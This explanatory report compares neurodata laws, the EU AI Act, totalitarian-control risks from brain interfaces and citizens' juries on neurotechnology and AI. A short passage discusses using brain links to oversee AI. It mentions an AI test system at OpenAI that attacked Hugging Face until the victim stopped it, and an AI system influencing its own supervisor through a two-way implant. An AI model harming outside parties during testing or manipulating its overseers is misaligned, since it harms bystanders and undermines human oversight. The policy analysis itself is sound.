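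The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nerves connect them to the rest of the body. A wristband that picks up nerve signals on their way to the hand could therefore fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado's law has an odder limitation. It covers biological data, the category that includes neurodata, only if the data is used or intended for "identification purposes", according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. Read literally, the law would protect brain waves used to unlock a phone, but not the same brain waves if a company used them to judge the owner's mood.

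The rights attached to these definitions differ too. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. California lets consumers tell a business to limit its use of the data, but only if the business uses it to infer something about them. California's protection therefore already depends partly on how the data is used, even though its definition depends on where the data comes from.

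State officials do most of the enforcement. Cooley notes that most of the neurodata bills introduced in early 2026 would also rely on state attorneys general, while bills in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue. The legal scholar Nita Farahany chairs a committee working on a common proposal for the states, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes companies, unions and lawmakers in California competing to shape rules on how employers and others may use brain data.

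The three senators who had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate neurotechnology companies introduced a federal bill, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), in September 2025. It would direct the FTC to study the industry and develop a framework for regulating it. CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data* says this framework could lead to fines and court orders against companies that misuse neurodata. The bill would not itself give headset owners a right to delete their recordings or sue. Like the AI bills, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

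The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive uses of neurodata. But Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the agency must apply those tests case by case and cannot regulate medical devices directly. A company with a vague privacy policy may not learn where the limits are until the FTC takes it to court.

### What UNESCO and the OECD can enforce

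UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology by acclamation in November 2025, as Curtis recounts. The Recommendation covers much more than the American statutes. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and Britain, it applies to recordings from the nervous system and to other data that people can use to infer mental states, such as eye movements, heart rhythms and the skin's electrical conductance.

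The UNESCO Recommendation's workplace rules are especially detailed. It says employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time. Governments should forbid employers to collect data outside working hours or share it without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that the Recommendation asks states to prohibit using neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep.

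UNESCO's recommendation does not bind companies or give workers a way to take complaints to court. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to put a recommendation before their own authorities and report on what they have done, but UNESCO cannot fine those that do nothing. The United States, home to many of the companies concerned, has given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Inside Privacy suggests that the text may still serve as a model for legislation or support arguments under existing privacy law.

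The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a paper on neurodata in October 2026. The OECD also has no power to enforce its advice. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the paper recommends that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata and who is responsible for it, set common standards for sharing it securely, and cooperate across borders.

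The paper's evidence may be more useful than its advice. The OECD studied 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none mentioned contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies cannot represent the whole industry, but the finding suggests that companies holding recordings rarely meet the officials best equipped to ask about their reuse.

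### The argument for special protection

Supporters of special protection argue that neurodata reveals more about a person than other data does, that people cannot control what it reveals, and that existing law does not protect it. They conclude that a special legal category would provide that protection.

#### What neurodata reveals

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices can infer inner language, attention, emotion and sexual orientation, among other things, from signals at the scalp. They list inner language alongside attention, although no one has demonstrated a consumer headset that decodes sentences.

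Other data can also reveal a good deal about the mind. Horiuchi cites a study in which smartphone data helped predict how severe people's depression would become. In another, language models estimated personality traits from people's old Facebook posts. The estimates correlated with people's self-descriptions at 0.29 on average, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people (0.29 squared). An employer could still use such estimates, though they are weak evidence about any one applicant. An opinion article in MedCity News argues that heart-rate monitors, location histories and clicks are already a more practical way to influence people than headsets.

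The claim that neurodata reveals more is therefore strongest for implants, which can pick up deliberate inner speech, and weakest for the headsets that most neurodata laws were meant to address. The claim may become more accurate as decoders improve. Recordings last, so a company could reanalyse today's data with a better decoder in ten years.

#### What people can control

People cannot stop their neurons from firing the way they can stop themselves from writing an embarrassing message. They also cannot know what a future decoder will find in a recording of their brain activity, so their consent to all later uses is close to meaningless. This is a serious problem for American law, which has long relied on giving people notice and asking for their consent, as Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) observes.

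However, people cannot fully control their pupils, heart rate or typing rhythm either. A headset is also easier to avoid than a camera because the wearer can take it off, but someone who needs an implant to speak does not have that option. Lack of control is therefore a good reason to protect some neurodata, but it applies to much other data too.

#### What existing law misses

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the protection of consumer neurodata there depends heavily on the state where someone lives. Most other countries have general data protection laws, and Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata* argues that many of these laws' requirements will apply to consumer neurotechnology.

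Those laws don't automatically give neurodata the strictest protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for data about health, religion and political opinions, but Horiuchi notes that it has no general category for inferences about the mind. British law is similar, which surprised a citizens' jury that considered it. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* explains that British ministers can now add neurodata to the specially protected categories.

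Poor enforcement may matter more than missing legal categories. Adnan Jinnah, from Leicester in England, wore a Muse headband for several years to monitor his sleep. He did not know that its Canadian maker, Interaxon, might have used his recordings to train AI. The company confirmed to *Science* that it had trained a model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings after removing names and email addresses. Its privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this use, and Interaxon changed the policy after journalists asked about it.

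British law already requires companies to tell people why they are using their personal data. A new category would have helped Jinnah only if a regulator had checked that companies complied. *Science* examined the privacy policies of 57 companies and found that four had no policy and another 11 had policies that covered only visitors to their websites, according to Mediafax. A regulator could have found those failures quickly with its existing powers.

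#### What a special category would change

*Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* argues for rules designed for neurodata, by analogy with genetic privacy laws, and does not insist on a new human right. This approach is sensible because a legislature can set retention periods and security standards much more easily than a court can derive them from a constitutional principle.

Ienca, who helped start the debate in 2017, and Farahany both worry that the new laws focus on raw recordings, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*. A company could still combine neurodata with other information, infer someone's political loyalties, and sell the conclusion. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers protecting neurodata necessary but far from sufficient, because so much other data also allows inferences about the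 mind.

### Developing the rights that exist

Bublitz thinks the call for neurorights starts from a mistake, because relevant rights already exist. Freedom of thought entered international human rights law in the years after the Second World War. A right to mental integrity appeared in the Americas in the 1960s, and the EU adopted one in 2000. In an interview with UOC, he warns that new rights could be weaker than these, and that the campaign for them distracts from interpreting and enforcing the existing ones.

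He thinks existing law is incomplete. He would ban revealing or altering a person's thoughts without their consent, even if this made policing more difficult, and would strictly regulate consumer devices. He is also open to new criminal offences and a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. He disagrees with the neurorights movement mostly about whether such rules need to be based on a new fundamental right.

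Support for new rights has weakened. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, reports that the Neurorights Foundation removed from its website a mission statement calling for new human rights. He argues that the EU's AI Act may make such rights unnecessary, since it bans some forms of manipulation and restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools, including when the AI processes brain signals.

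The main weakness of Bublitz's approach is that the existing rights are vague. The UN Human Rights Committee last issued guidance on freedom of thought in 1993, and Alegre wants it to explain how the right applies to technology. Bublitz himself says that suitable cases may take years to reach the courts. Human rights law also directly binds governments but not companies, so a headset owner usually depends on a legislature to turn the right into rules that companies must obey.

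That makes the approach more convincing in Europe, which has data protection authorities and an enforceable charter of rights, than in the United States. An American whose headset maker sells her recordings gets little practical help from an international right to freedom of thought. She needs a statute, though it need not be limited to neurodata.

### Regulating the source or the use

A source-based law protects data because it came from the nervous system, while a use-based law restricts what people may do with data from any source. The European Commission restricted use in 2020, when it let Google buy the fitness company Fitbit on condition that Google kept Fitbit's health data separate and did not use it for targeted advertising.

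Muñoz favours regulation by use partly because it would protect people without obstructing research. According to The Transmitter, differences in how state laws define neurodata make it harder for scientists to share recordings. A laboratory studying how the brain processes vision may hold the same kind of data as a company that profiles customers but pose a very different danger. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly recommends protecting people from inferences about their mental and health states, whatever data is used to make them.

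Horiuchi proposes a compromise in which the rules would apply when technology produces a score, label or other output that someone treats as evidence about an identifiable person's mind. Some duties would begin when a company sets up a system to collect data for such an inference, others when the system produces the inference, and others when somebody uses it. The strictness of the duties would depend on the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the inference affects a major decision and whether the person can realistically refuse.

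#### The same attention score from three sources

Consider a call centre that gives each worker an attention score out of 100 every hour and dismisses the people with the lowest averages. It could calculate the score from an EEG headset, a webcam that follows the eyes, or software that monitors typing. Assume that all three methods are equally accurate. The worker loses the same job for the same reason, but the law may treat her differently:

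| Rule | Headset | Eye movements | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's neurodata provision** | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| **Colorado's and Connecticut's provisions** | Not protected, because these privacy laws exclude people acting as employees | Not protected | Not protected |
| **EU AI Act's workplace ban, if attention counts as an emotion** | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if the software uses typing rhythm, but not if it uses the words |
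| **UNESCO's Recommendation** | Covered, but not binding | Covered, but not binding | Covered, but not binding |
| **A law against dismissing workers over inferred attention** | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

California's result is hard to defend because the neurodata provision protects the worker against the method she is most likely to notice. She knows that she is wearing a headset, but she may never discover that software is timing her keystrokes. California's general privacy law still applies to the other two methods, but its protection is weaker.

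The scope of the European ban depends on what counts as an emotion. The Commission's guidelines list inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use in schools, so inferring workers' attention is probably banned too. The guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric data, but Horiuchi points out that they place analysis of written text outside the ban, so an employer could avoid the ban by judging attention from what workers write. The Act also exempts medical and safety uses, which might allow a haulage company to monitor whether its drivers are falling asleep.

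A law against the dismissals covers all three methods equally, but it applies only once a worker is dismissed. If the call centre dismisses nobody but keeps a year of headset recordings and sells them to an AI company, it has not broken this law, although the workers have lost control of their data. California's law would give the workers some protection at this point.

Typing records can also reveal more than their collector first wanted to know. Researchers have used typing rhythm to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. Limits on keeping and selling data should therefore cover data from all three methods if the employer collected it to draw conclusions about workers' minds. Horiuchi's earlier duties would fill this gap in purely use-based regulation.

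Under that scheme, all three versions of the score would fall into the strictest class of permitted uses, because they affect someone's employment. The call centre would have to show that the score measured attention among its own workers, let them contest it, and give a human reviewer authority to overrule it. Where feasible, it would also have to offer an equivalent assessment that didn't infer their mental states. Horiuchi acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme's thresholds in practice, and seven questions with several exceptions would be a lot for a small employer to apply.

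Some rules should still depend on the source of the data. If the call centre's headset also stimulated the brain to keep workers alert, a false reading could change how a person felt or behaved, which no typing monitor can do by itself. An implant adds the risks of surgery and dependence on the maker. Horiuchi would therefore add safety duties for such devices and forbid, by default, stimulation that significantly affects people without their consent. The European Group on Ethics wants governments to look beyond individual devices and data privacy, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

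Source-based rules are easier to enforce in one respect, because an inspector can see whether an employer uses headsets. Under a use-based law, an employer could claim that it dismissed a worker for poor sales and never looked at her attention score. The law would therefore need to require employers to tell workers which inferences they draw about them and to record every decision that relies on one. Without those records, the worker would have no way to show that her employer had misused the score.

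## Effects of AI-driven brain interfaces on society and political power

A worker who can contest her attention score still has no say over the model that produced it, which may have been trained on thousands of other people's recordings. Consent and data rights protect people individually. Some ethicists think this is too narrow for systems that combine AI with brain interfaces, because the owner of such a system could learn about people who never consented and gradually influence a whole population.

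### What individual consent leaves out

Much of the concern is about brain foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on brain recordings from many people, often by having the network fill in hidden parts of a recording. Developers can then adapt the model to a task such as detecting seizures with far fewer examples than they would otherwise need. Companies have already collected tens of millions of hours of EEG, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, so the 50,000 hours Interaxon used are a small part of the total.

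Combining AI with brain science could help many patients. Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain* describes the work of Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist in Marseille who wants to let doctors choose treatments using a computer model of each patient's brain.

But pooling recordings weakens the protection that consent gives. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley and colleagues, 2026) examines the privacy, consent, bias and benefit-sharing problems this reuse creates. An epilepsy patient who let a hospital record her brain activity in 2015 may object too late, because information is very hard to remove from a model once a company has trained on it, as Mediafax points out. Deleting her name doesn't fully protect her either, because brain rhythms differ enough between people to help identify them. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To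 Train AI* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that privacy risks may remain.

Refusing to contribute recordings gives only limited protection. If the pooled recordings contain a pattern that often accompanies low mood, the company can look for that pattern in a new customer whose recordings it never used for training. Members of a British citizens' jury also pointed out that refusing may not be realistic at work or school, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data*.

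### The European ethics group's statement

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the European Commission independent advice, addressed this problem in a statement of 8 September 2026. The group defines neuro-AI infrastructures in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* as the hardware, software and practices through which organisations collect, process and reuse neurodata to build and run AI-powered neurotechnology. The definition includes cloud services, business practices and institutions as well as devices. For example, one company might make a sleep headband, another store the recordings, a third train a model on them, and an insurer buy the resulting scores. Each could obey the rules that apply to it without anyone examining the whole arrangement.

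The group is also concerned about feedback loops, in which a system infers a person's mental state, responds to it and learns from the reaction. For example, an app might choose news videos to keep a headset wearer calm. After a few weeks, it learns that reports of police violence upset her and stops showing them. She likes the app, and nobody meant to change her politics. Her consent is a weak safeguard because the app has influenced the person who decides whether to keep using it.

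An app could do much of this without a headset by recording which videos a user skips. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

ERA Portal Austria lists the group's five recommendations. Their probable effects on EU law are as follows:

| Recommendation | EU law now | What would change |
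|---|---|---|
| **Define and strengthen protection for neurodata and inferences from it** | The GDPR has special rules for health data and some other categories, but not for neurodata as such | Companies would need a specific justification, such as explicit consent, to use neurodata or what they infer from it |
| **Develop brain foundation models responsibly** | The Commission applies the AI Act's general-purpose rules mainly to models that generate language, images or video | Developers of brain models would get duties of their own, for instance to document training data |
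| **Protect people from disproportionate control in consequential settings** | The GDPR restricts important decisions that software makes alone | Limits could also cover a manager or insurer who relies on an inferred mental state |
| **Build public-interest governance capacity** | Separate authorities handle data, devices and AI | Companies would have no new duties, but public bodies would gain expertise and possibly infrastructure |
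| **Carry out a "fitness check" of existing law** | Several laws overlap, and some uses fall between them | Nothing at first, though the Commission might later propose amendments |

The Commission is free to reject these recommendations. Stronger protection for neurodata would affect companies soonest, but it would not address the group's main concern if it only led to more careful consent forms. The recommendation on public capacity is vaguer but addresses the problem more directly, because someone has to be able to study the headband maker, the model developer and the insurer together.

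### What the AI Act already prohibits

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

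The Act's preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game with a brain-reading headset that secretly trains players to reveal bank details. Under the guidelines, the ban on manipulation does not cover brain interfaces in general. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

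A closed-loop headset that used AI to excite a gambler just before an app offered her another bet would probably meet every condition, because she could not perceive the stimulation, it would make her bet more, and she might lose her savings. If a headset instead made each of a million wearers slightly fonder of a politician, the requirement of significant harm would be much harder to meet. The Act counts harm to groups, but a small shift in opinion doesn't obviously count as significant harm.

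Small effects can still matter. In a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users, a message about voting led an estimated 340,000 more people to vote, although it raised turnout among those who saw it by less than half a percentage point.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools covers EEG as well as cameras, because brain signals are physiological data. The ban has the medical and safety exceptions that complicated the call-centre case. Outside work and education, a shop or a dating app may infer emotions if it tells people and meets the Act's other requirements. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to the prohibited practices. An intelligence service, which may have the most reason to look for dissent, could therefore fall outside both bans.

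#### The gaps that critics see

In *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, the lawyer Vincenzo Colarocco argues that the manipulation ban depends on the technology used instead of the harm done. Colarocco points out that a company can make a feed compulsive without any AI system through A/B testing, by showing users different versions and keeping the one that holds them longest. A brain stimulator that followed a fixed rule written by an engineer might also escape the ban. Colarocco would ban manipulation that subverts people's ability to decide for themselves, whatever the method. This would close the gap, but courts would then have to separate manipulation from vigorous advertising without a narrow definition.

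His second criticism is that the GDPR's strictest rules don't cover psychological profiles inferred from ordinary behaviour. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2022, when it held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, such as sexual orientation, gets the same protection as the fact itself. The strictest rules would still not cover a gullibility score.

Colarocco also objects that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, treats a brain implant like a thermostat. The objection is stronger for consumer headsets than for medical implants, which the law leaves to separate medical device rules.

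Elizalde Carranza is more optimistic. In UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), he says that using AI and neurotechnology to "rewrite a person's mind" would be illegal under the Act. He and Colarocco are partly discussing different cases. The Act works well against a device that overpowers someone's will, but poorly against one that slightly influences a million people.

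#### The amending regulation of July 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, keeping both bans in force but postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. A mood-reading headset for home use counts as high-risk, so its maker has 16 more months to meet the Act's standards for risk management, data quality and human oversight. The delay matters less for implants, because their makers already need a certifier's approval under medical device law.

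### Could brain interfaces make dictatorship permanent?

All these rules depend on a government that wants to restrain the technology. In *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) considers one that wants to use it. "X-risk" is existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Rafferty (2021) made the same case in the *Journal of Futures Studies*.

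If a state could fit almost everyone with brain interfaces that detect or alter dissent, it could stop opposition before anyone acted on it. Nobody inside the country could then remove the government, and nuclear weapons would deter outsiders from trying. Free countries would gradually disappear, because democracies would still sometimes collapse but dictatorships no longer would.

Rafferty multiplied five estimates to get the probability of permanent global totalitarianism based on BCIs within a century:

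| | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone develops suitable BCIs and they become popular** | 70% | 85% |
| **At least one state uses them to control its population** | 30% | 70% |
| **This kind of rule spreads worldwide** | 5% | 10% |
| **It reaches practically everyone** | 90% | 95% |
| **It lasts indefinitely** | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | 0.85% | 5.4% |

The calculation is useful because it makes the assumptions easy to challenge, but the cautious total would fall below 0.1% if the chance of suitable BCIs were 7% instead of 70%. Rafferty thought such BCIs were more likely to arrive this century than artificial general intelligence. AI has since advanced much faster than implants, which makes that ranking doubtful and gives a dictator other tools.

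#### Detecting and altering dissent

No current device can reliably detect political opinions, and even implants pick up only fragments of spontaneous inner speech. *A Survey on Brain-Computer Interaction* (2022) calls it a misconception that BCIs extract information from unwilling users. BCIs aren't normally meant to do this, but the fragments that implants pick up show that the technology doesn't rule it out.

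People can also resist having their thoughts decoded. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that volunteers could defeat a decoder for brain scans by silently counting or telling themselves a different story. A decoder trained on one person also worked poorly on others, but this limit may shrink because developers of brain foundation models are trying to overcome such differences between people.

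Even a much better detector would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a country's 100 million people oppose the government, and that a headset correctly classifies 90% of opponents and 90% of everyone else. It would flag 900,000 opponents and 9.9 million loyal citizens, so only one in 12 of the people flagged would be an opponent. A ruthless government might accept these errors, because people who believed the headset worked might confess or try to avoid forbidden thoughts, much as some people confess when they face a lie detector.

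There is even less evidence that a device can change what people believe. Deep brain stimulation can alter mood and motivation, sometimes causing apathy or mania as a side effect, but nobody has used it to produce loyalty to a government. The CIA's MKUltra programme experimented with mind control for about 20 years without finding a reliable method. A state could try to punish dissenting thoughts with painful stimulation, but it would first need a reliable way to detect them, and people might learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the device didn't recognise.

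#### Fitting devices to a population

Implanted brain interfaces reveal the most but are the hardest to deploy widely. If 1,000 surgeons each implanted two people a day for 250 days a year, they would need 200 years to reach 100 million people. Surgical robots could shorten this considerably, but every patient would still need an operation and aftercare. Headsets are cheap, but they reveal much less, movement disturbs their signals, and wearers can take them off.

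Rafferty expects BCIs to spread gradually because people will want them for medical and economic reasons. He thinks a government might take control of them later. This path is more plausible than forced surgery, since people bought smartphones voluntarily and governments now use the phones to track them. Weak security would also help a government that wanted access. Ienca and colleagues found in 2018 that most consumer BCIs did not share data securely, and Ienca told Scientific American that he believed this had not changed.

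*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* (2020) cites EEG trackers in Chinese classrooms as a sign that people interested in surveillance have noticed BCIs. Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet linked to an investment fund, reports that the Chinese government and bodies connected to it have funded the headband maker BrainCo for almost a decade. State funding doesn't prove a plan for political surveillance, and the US military has long paid for BCI research too. In 2019, local officials had a school in Zhejiang province stop using BrainCo headbands after pictures of children wearing them caused public anger.

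A government looking for opponents also has cheaper methods, such as tracking their phones, filming their streets and having AI read their messages. These methods miss people who hide their views very carefully, and Rafferty's argument depends on how important it is to catch them.

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. A dictator with a reliable mind-reading device might therefore need to implant it in only a few thousand officers and officials, which surgeons could do in a few weeks. This makes the argument that implants could entrench dictators stronger than if nearly everyone needed one, but no such device exists.

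#### Whether such a state could fall

BCIs could do enormous damage even without making dictatorship permanent. Suppose that in each century a free country has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship and a dictatorship has a 10% chance of becoming free. In the long run, half of all countries would be free. If BCIs cut a dictatorship's chance of becoming free to 1% a century, only about 9% of countries would be free, and if they cut it to zero, none would.

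However, a state that relied on implants would have new weaknesses. It would need technicians to maintain them, factories to supply parts, and programmers whom the ruler could trust with everyone's brain, perhaps including the ruler's own. Anyone who gained control of the software could take over the state. Free countries could also use reliable mind-reading to protect themselves, for example by checking whether generals were planning a coup or whether foreign leaders were breaking an arms treaty. Their citizens might reasonably refuse to allow that, so the technology could still favour dictators.

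Democracies would find it much easier to forbid remote government access to implants while a few dozen people have them than after millions depend on them.

### Joining brains to AI to keep control of it

Elon Musk draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same imagined technology. Since Neuralink's early days, he has argued that people exchange information with computers too slowly through fingers and speech, and that a direct link to the brain would help them keep up with AI and so avoid losing control of it. Burns, in *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, explores a more modest version of this idea, in which BCIs would, within about five years, let people supervise AI in real time and intervene faster.

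Current implants do not give anyone a speed advantage, since even T15 communicates much more slowly than most people talk. Better electrodes will help, but the brain itself may limit the speed. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If that's right, most of the capacity of a faster connection between brain and computer would go unused.

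In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that enhanced humans could keep up with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months, because the AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. A system combining the two would soon be AI in almost every respect. Shulman allows that enhancement could still help people make better decisions early on, for instance about how to align the first very capable systems. Brain implants would have to improve thinking within a few years to provide this benefit.

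The version Burns explores is easier to defend, since the brain produces a recognisable electrical response when someone notices a mistake. In 2017, researchers in Boston used that response to make a robot correct itself when a person watching saw it choose the wrong bin. This only works if the person is watching and understands what is going wrong. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own testing only after the victim had stopped it. A faster brain link would not have helped someone who did not know there was anything to stop.

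If only people with brain implants could supervise advanced AI, everyone else would depend on a small group they had not chosen, and that group would depend on the implants' maker. If the implants carried signals in both directions, an AI system could also influence its supervisor. Neuralink may greatly help paralysed people, but that would not show that implants help the public control AI.

### Overseeing a system that shapes judgement

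Rafferty and Musk both imagine people whose thinking depends on the system they are supposed to control. Democratic accountability needs a forum whose members can reach their own conclusions. If a device has changed what voters want, their approval of its maker is poor evidence that the maker deserves it.

Schools, newspapers and advertisers already pose this difficulty, since they influence the voters who decide how to regulate them. But people can read a newspaper they disagree with and criticise it in another. A closed-loop system could influence each person differently, and nobody else would see what it did. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Dangers of Neurocapitalism* warns of a "person-model", a model of someone so detailed that whoever owned it would gain control over communication with that person.

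A medical case suggests one way to approach the problem. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. They switched the stimulator off before asking whether he wanted to keep using it, and he said yes, even though that meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His choice carried weight because he made it while the device was not affecting his mood.

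A society can do something similar by keeping some of the people who judge a system free from its influence. A regulator could require a company to withhold an adaptive feature from a random group of users and let an independent evaluator compare their opinions with everyone else's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided opinion, the evaluator would need about 39,000 people in each group, which a large platform could easily provide. With 2,000 in each group, the evaluator could reliably detect only shifts of more than four points, so a small headset maker's influence might go unnoticed, though it would also affect fewer people.

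Citizens can therefore oversee a system that influences them if enough people remain outside it and someone has the legal power to compare users with non-users. The public capacity that the European ethics group recommends could include that power. It would be most useful before brain interfaces become common, because once almost everyone uses a system, there may be no comparison group left.

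## Citizens' juries, public consultation and elections

People who can still judge a technology for themselves also need a way to act on their judgement. They can be heard, advise or decide. An authority that only collects people's opinions, for example through an online form, owes them little more than a fair summary. People advise when they study a question and recommend an answer that the authority may reject. They decide when the result binds the authority, as in an election. A town considering a data centre could hold a public hearing, ask a panel of residents for a recommendation, or put the plan to a binding vote.

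### How a citizens' jury works

A citizens' jury, often called an assembly if it is larger, brings ordinary people together to advise on a question. Organisers typically choose the members by lot, brief them, give them time to deliberate, and then publish their recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a Swiss technical university did this in November 2025.

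The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers therefore held a weighted lottery, which gave people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the 40 people who took part. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a strong interest in AI.

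The members heard from experts and two members of parliament. Working in small groups, they identified eight sets of issues and narrowed them to five. They then drafted 20 proposals, edited them and approved the final wording. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI practices, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

### Britain's jury on neurotechnology

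The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is preparing guidance for companies that handle neurodata. In February 2026 it used money from a government fund to commission the innovation foundation Nesta to run a citizens' jury. Nesta recruited 20 people who broadly reflected the UK population, and reported the results in *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*. The jury met online three times over two weeks in March, for about eight hours in total, to consider how to "make the most of the benefits of neurotechnology while managing the risks".

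Short videos and question sessions with specialists introduced the subject. An ICO official explained the regulator's role. Emilė Radytė of Samphire Neuroscience, which makes a brain-stimulation headset, covered devices for wellbeing, and another ICO official covered the workplace. Beth Parkin, an academic at the University of Westminster, discussed education, including trials on Chinese schoolchildren. Harry Lambert of the Institute of Neurotechnology and Law joined her to answer questions about ethics and law.

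Most jurors knew little about neurotechnology at first. They came to like devices that help people sleep or warn a tired driver, but opposed using neurodata to monitor how well workers or pupils concentrate. They feared that employers would punish people whose brains didn't fit a "normal" range. A few neurodivergent jurors disagreed about schools, because their own teachers had misunderstood their needs and they thought the technology might help.

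Nesta's staff drew the main recommendations from transcripts and polls:

- no blanket ban, but a high bar for approval, with some uses restricted and others judged case by case;
- restrictions on collecting neurodata from children and from adults who may be unable to give informed consent;
- restrictions on using neurodata for targeted advertising or automated decisions about services such as insurance;
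- stricter standards for devices that stimulate the brain as well as record it, and medical-grade testing for devices sold with clinical claims;
- a new legal category for neurodata;
- opt-in consent in plain language, with privacy protections built into the device.

Nesta also gave each juror 10 points to divide among six ways of building trust. The three measures for regulators or lawmakers received more points than the three for companies. A few jurors wanted penalties stronger than fines, and one suggested withdrawing a company's licence to trade in the UK.

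The ICO published the findings on 22 July, as Mondaq reports. It said it would discuss them with industry, hold a workshop on consent, harmful design and the reuse of neurodata, and then issue formal guidance. In setting out these plans, the ICO did not say which recommendations it accepts. The guidance is also late. In 2023 the regulator planned to release it by 2025, according to Research Live's *‘Major risk’ of neurotech being biased, warns UK data regulator*, but it was still forthcoming when Mondaq summarised the jury's work in September 2026. The ICO cannot create the new legal category itself, because ministers hold that power.

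There is some reason to expect the jury to have an effect. The ICO's *Technology and Innovation* page says the regulator used an earlier jury's recommendations when drafting guidance on internet-connected products such as fitness trackers and smart speakers.

### Assemblies and forums on AI

The main public exercises on AI in 2025 and 2026 varied in size and in what happened to their results:

| | Participants | Subject | What happens to the results |
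|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, October 2025** | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about people | Researchers compare opinions with those of control groups |
| **United States and India, November 2025** | 503 | AI agents | Researchers brief the companies taking part |
| **French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025** | 40, over four days | AI in general | 20 proposals to politicians and society |
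| **Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026** | 29, for about 40 hours | The county's use of AI | 35 recommendations, which the county council agreed in advance to answer |
| **European Union, autumn 2026** | About 150, in three sessions | Democratic resilience, including AI | 23 recommendations to inform the European Commission's work |

The first two were deliberative forums run by Stanford University. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey participants before and after they discuss a subject, and compare them with a control group of similar people who did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. The lab held the forum on AI agents with companies including Meta and Microsoft.

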